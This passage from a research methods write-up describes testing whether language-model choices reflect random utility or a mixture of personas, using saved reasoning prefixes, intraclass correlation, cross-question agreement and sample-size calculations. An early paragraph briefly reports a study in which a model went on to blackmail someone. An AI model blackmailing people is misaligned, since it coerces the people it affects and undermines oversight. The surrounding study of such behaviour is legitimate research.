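Lowering the temperature only for the answer changes the single chooser's share but barely changes the mixture's. Lowering it only for the prefix does the opposite. In the last row, both temperatures fall together, as in an ordinary sweep, and the single chooser and the mixture give the same share.

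Changing the prefix temperature might move the mixture's share in either direction, depending on how the openings branch, so the test is whether the share moves at all. The gaps show why it moved. If the model draws from a fixed set of preferences, the gaps should stay clustered around +4 and −4 while the number of gaps in each cluster changes. If the clusters drift towards zero as the prefix temperature rises, the text may be getting worse, and the experimenter should stop at a lower temperature.

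Sorting prefixes by their gaps is better than sorting them by what they appear to argue. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation, which read like motives, had almost no effect on whether a model went on to blackmail someone.

### Splitting the variance

Sun and Zhang's identity splits the variance of choices into a between-prefix part and a within-prefix part. If b now denotes the probability of A after a given prefix, the between-prefix part is the variance of b and the within-prefix part is the average of b(1 − b). At T = 1, the mixture's total variance is 0.213, with 0.195 between prefixes and 0.018 within them. The single chooser has b = 0.70 after every prefix, so all of its variance, 0.21, is within prefixes.

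The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-group part divided by the total. It is 0.92 for the mixture and 0 for the single chooser. If the experimenter has drawn answers instead of reading probabilities, the variance of the prefixes' observed shares will exaggerate the between-prefix part, because small samples differ by chance. With five answers per prefix, the single chooser's observed shares have a variance of 0.042, a fifth of the total, even though the prefixes are all alike. *The Chameleon's Limit* uses a standard formula that corrects for this:

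ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

Here k is the number of answers per group, MSW is the average variance within groups, and MSB is k times the variance of the group averages.

In that paper the groups are 1,144 personas described in the prompt. The ICC for the style of their self-introductions, written at T = 0.9, was 0.505 for Qwen3-4B and 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play. So about 83% of the stylistic variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions came from sampling. Qwen3-4B relied heavily on a template, with 13.6% of its introductions sharing one pattern of opening sentence. A template leaves little room for random variation within a persona, so Qwen3-4B's higher ICC doesn't mean that its personas were more vivid. Because an ICC can be high when the groups differ a lot or when there is little noise, the experimenter should report the between-group and within-group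 variances as well as the ICC.

The closest precedent for the whole protocol is a study of beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about questions such as whether a patient has kidney disease, or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf. For each of 30 cases in three domains, they sampled five pieces of reasoning at T = 1 and then five separate probability estimates from each piece. The ICC was typically about 0.5, so the saved reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. The other half includes differences in new reasoning as well as noise in the final number, because Smolin and Wilder also prompted the models to reason before giving each estimate. They did not vary the temperature.

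Option order can produce a high ICC without any change in preference. If the single chooser adds 4 logits to the first-listed option, and the experimenter uses one order for half of the prefixes and the reverse order for the rest, the ICC is 0.91, almost exactly what the mixture would give. The experimenter can remove this problem by testing copies of every prefix with both orders and averaging the two gaps.

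A mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once, can handle order, wording and prefix together. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, used one to study seven language models. They told the models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and had them fill in a symptom questionnaire in up to 50 separate conversations per condition. The persona condition explained 92.3% of the variance in scores, and 6.8% remained between conversations with identical instructions. The 92.3% is high largely because the personas were so far apart, with average scores from 1.2 to 29.0 on a 36-point scale. In a test of random preference the instructions never change, so the relevant variation is the kind found between conversations with identical instructions.

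### Where to end the prefix

If the saved text ends with "so I would take the sure payment", the answer is nearly fixed and the ICC will be close to 1 under almost any account. If the text stops after three words, the choice may still be open. It therefore makes sense to try several cut-off points. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each piece of reasoning after a fixed fraction of its tokens and lets the model continue from there. It does this to find reliable answers, since correct answers tend to reappear more often than wrong ones, but the same cuts would show when a choice becomes settled.

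The way the ICC changes with the cut point helps distinguish an answer built up during the reasoning from a persona revealed at the start. For the earlier model that answers with the majority of its three written points, the ICC is 0.24 after one point, 0.49 after two and 1 after three. If the first words revealed a persona, the ICC would be 0.92 at every cut. In a related case, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced and put longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. The model's tendency to give the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence.

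Some of the within-prefix variance may also arise because more than one persona is still plausible given the prefix. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about models trained on several strategies, where the best prediction is an average over strategies until the text makes all but one very unlikely. Suppose each prefix makes one of our two personas 90% likely. The ICC then falls from 0.92 to 0.52, and the remaining variance looks like response noise, although each persona is as decisive as before. If the prefixes give no information about the persona, the ICC is zero.

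A longer prefix determines more of the persona a model has when it chooses. Kang and colleagues suggest using long life stories to hold a base model to roughly one person. But a model that has just written a life story may have adopted a persona it would never have used to answer an ordinary question, so the experimenter should start with the kind of text the model normally writes before it chooses.

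### Different arguments or different preferences?

A high ICC shows that the text determined the choice, but the prefixes may differ only in their arguments, as they do in the three-point model.

A preference should carry over to other questions. The experimenter can take fresh copies of each prefix about the €30 and the gamble, and ask whether the model would take a steady job or join a start-up, and whether it would choose an established treatment or a new one. Suppose the model chooses the cautious option about 70% of the time on each of two such questions, and the same two personas, with gaps of 4 logits, determine its choices on both. The two answers will then agree (both cautious or both bold) after about 96% of prefixes. If the variation comes from independent noise, they will agree only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. Agreement will also be 58% if the variation comes from arguments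 that bear only on the first question. With five questions, all five answers will agree after 91% of prefixes under the mixture of personas and 17% under independent noise.

Milder preferences give weaker agreement. If the gaps on the second question are only 1 logit, the answers agree 72% of the time at T = 1, against 54% by chance. Lowering the answer temperature to 0.25 raises agreement to 98%, against 58% by chance. The chance figure depends on the shares, so the experimenter must recalculate it at every temperature.

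Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this test too. They saved 20 pieces of reasoning per case and added each of 16 prompts to a separate copy of every piece. Some prompts asked for the probability of, say, kidney disease, and others asked for decisions that depend on it, such as whether to screen the patient. Answers to one kind of prompt generally predicted answers to the other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case. But all 16 prompts concerned the same unknown fact, so a single persuasive argument about the patient could explain the result. That is fine for a study of beliefs, but a test for preferences needs questions that share no facts.

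Agreement can still result from word overlap, since a prefix full of words like "safe" and "secure" may raise the probability of any option described in similar words. The questions should describe the cautious option in neutral terms, and some should describe the bold option in reassuring ones. If the agreement persists, a stable preference becomes the better explanation.

### Why each question needs its own copy

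Asking all the questions in one conversation would be simpler, but each answer could then influence the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this influence in 22 open-weight models. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked whether chess is physically demanding. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so any difference in the model's next answer had to come from it.

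That single token shifted the log-odds of the second answer, and such a shift can be mistaken for evidence of a persona. Suppose a single noisy chooser picks the cautious option 70% of the time overall on each of two questions, but its log-odds of choosing caution on the second are 2 higher after a cautious first answer than after a bold one. Its two answers then agree 76% of the time, compared with 58% if they were independent.

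The experimenter can't easily correct for this afterwards, because the first answer makes some second answers more like it and others less like it. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that carried the effect. Armstrong removed most of the influence by blocking one direction in the models' internal activations, but in two models this also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Armstrong's paired questions were about the same thing, so the effect may be weaker for unrelated questions. Separate copies avoid the influence altogether and take little extra compute, since the model doesn't have to write the prefix again.

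### Choosing the questions

The best questions are ones the model answers both ways. Macar and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of prompts about whether to interview a job applicant, and kept eight with variable answers, which averaged 46% "yes". Questions this close to 50% are nearly useless in a plain temperature sweep but the most useful with saved prefixes, because a single chooser is split evenly after every prefix, while a mixture is close to 0% "yes" after some prefixes and 100% after others.

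The personas also have to disagree about the question, which may happen less often than expected. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for seven personas, including the default assistant, over 6,000 tasks. Only an "evil" persona had preferences opposite to those of several others. On a question picked at random, a model could therefore switch personas on every run and still give the same answer.

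To find better questions, the experimenter can describe different people in the prompt and see which answers change. Zhou and colleagues measured such shifts, fitting the effects on 181 questions and testing them on 45 new ones. Testing on new data makes sense here too, since a question chosen because its first hundred answers happened to split evenly will often look more one-sided on the next hundred. The experimenter would choose questions using the persona descriptions, then drop the descriptions and sample new prefixes for the test.

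Some models give more varied answers than others. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave no persona description, the standard deviation of questionnaire scores was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, looks like the better subject, although much of its variation could be noise.

### How many draws?

An experimenter needs about 130 independent draws at each temperature to distinguish a share of 0.70 from one of 0.845 with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Calculating the sample size in advance avoids a flat but inconclusive result like the one Helzner obtained for Claude.

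Answers that share a prefix aren't independent, so drawing m answers from each prefix multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. For the mixture, drawing ten answers per prefix multiplies it by about 9.3, so 130 independent draws become roughly 1,200 answers from 120 prefixes. This reduces the number of prefixes by only ten, so collecting more prefixes is usually better than drawing more answers from each.

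Using the same prefixes at both answer temperatures makes the comparison much more precise by removing differences between prefixes. With 130 prefixes and one answer per prefix at each of T = 1 and T = 0.5, the standard error of the mixture's change in share is 1.2 points, compared with 5.7 points for two separate sets of 130 prefixes. Changing the prefix temperature always requires new prefixes, and detecting the mixture's rise from 0.693 to 0.832 takes about 145 at each setting.

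The other two measurements need less data. With 100 prefixes and ten answers from each, a single chooser's estimated ICC should fall within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. In the cross-question test with 20 prefixes, the mixture would almost always produce matching answers after at least 17 of them, while independent noise would produce that much agreement about 1% of the time.

Rare preferences take many more calls to study. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick one destination from 300 airports for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. It chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate calls at T = 0.2. In 300 calls at T = 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, 3% of the time. It never chose any other airport. Huang and colleagues concluded that estimating the rare choices would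 take thousands of calls.

If a persona appears in 1% of prefixes, a test needs 299 prefixes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 2,500 to estimate its weight with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Extra answers from each prefix don't help, because the model draws the persona only once per prefix.

To avoid sampling many choices, Huang and colleagues had the model write out a probability for each airport. The probabilities for the most likely destinations settled within a few samples, while those for the unlikely ones kept changing. But these probabilities were very different from the model's actual choices. At T = 1 they covered 34 airports, while the choices covered two. They may be predictions of what a traveller would do, and they can't replace repeated choices in a test of why those choices vary.

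### Comparing the fitted models

The experimenter can also fit the rival accounts directly. If a prefix led to a answers for A and c answers for B at answer temperature T, its likelihood is

L = Σ w(k) × S(g(k)/T)^a × [1 − S(g(k)/T)]^c

where the sum runs over the preferences in the set. The single-utility model has only one preference. The pure mixture has several, with gaps so large that the answer never contradicts them, and the combined model leaves both the weights and the gaps free. For several questions, the likelihood multiplies the terms for each question within a persona before adding across personas. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses this structure to predict people's survey answers, and links it to latent class analysis, an established method for finding hidden groups in questionnaire data.

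Separating these models with one question at a single temperature requires repeated answers from the same prefix, because with only one answer per prefix each model can match any share. In the running example with ten answers per prefix, each prefix typically favours the combined model over the single-utility model by a factor of about 100. About 17% of prefixes will also produce at least one answer that disagrees with the rest, which is impossible under the pure mixture. A sample of 20 prefixes has a 97% chance of including at least one such case. Adding a small tremble would let the pure mixture fit the answers at T = 1, but not at T = 2, where the rate of contrary answers should rise from 1.8% to 12%.

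The combined model contains the other two as special cases, so it always fits the same data at least as well as they do. A fair comparison therefore fits each model to some of the prefixes and scores it on the others. Holding out individual answers isn't enough, because the remaining answers from the same prefix would reveal its persona. It also helps to include a model in which the gaps follow a bell curve. Preferences may vary continuously, as risk attitudes do in Bhatia and Loomes's model, and a comparison that allowed only one or two preferences would then favour two personas that don't exist.

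### From results to conclusions

The table assumes one-token answers, both option orders for every prefix, and questions whose shares are well away from 0% and 100%.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ICC near zero, and the share responds only to the answer temperature | Random utility describes the choices after this kind of text | The logits may average over several personas, or a longer prefix may separate them |
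| High ICC on one question, but only chance agreement across questions | The text before the answer settles the choice, probably through arguments specific to the question | The model may have narrower preferences that these questions don't share |
| High ICC, and agreement above chance on new, neutrally worded questions | The model draws a preference that lasts at least as long as the prefix, as random preference requires | Whether there are a few distinct personas or a smooth range |
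| The same, with contrary answers within prefixes that become more common at higher answer temperatures | The combined model | Some of the apparent noise may come from personas that the prefix hasn't separated |
| The prefix temperature changes how many prefixes favour each option, but not the size of the gaps | Temperature changes the mixture weights and leaves the preferences alone | Which weights, if any, count as the model's normal ones |
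| The prefix temperature changes the gaps themselves | Temperature changes the preferences or damages the text, so the sweep is not clean | Whether a narrower range of temperatures would be |
| High ICC that disappears after averaging over option order | Position bias | Whether a preference would appear on questions where the bias is weaker |
| An uneven split after a single prefix that doesn't change with answer temperature | A fault in the set-up, since the softmax formula rules this out | Both accounts |
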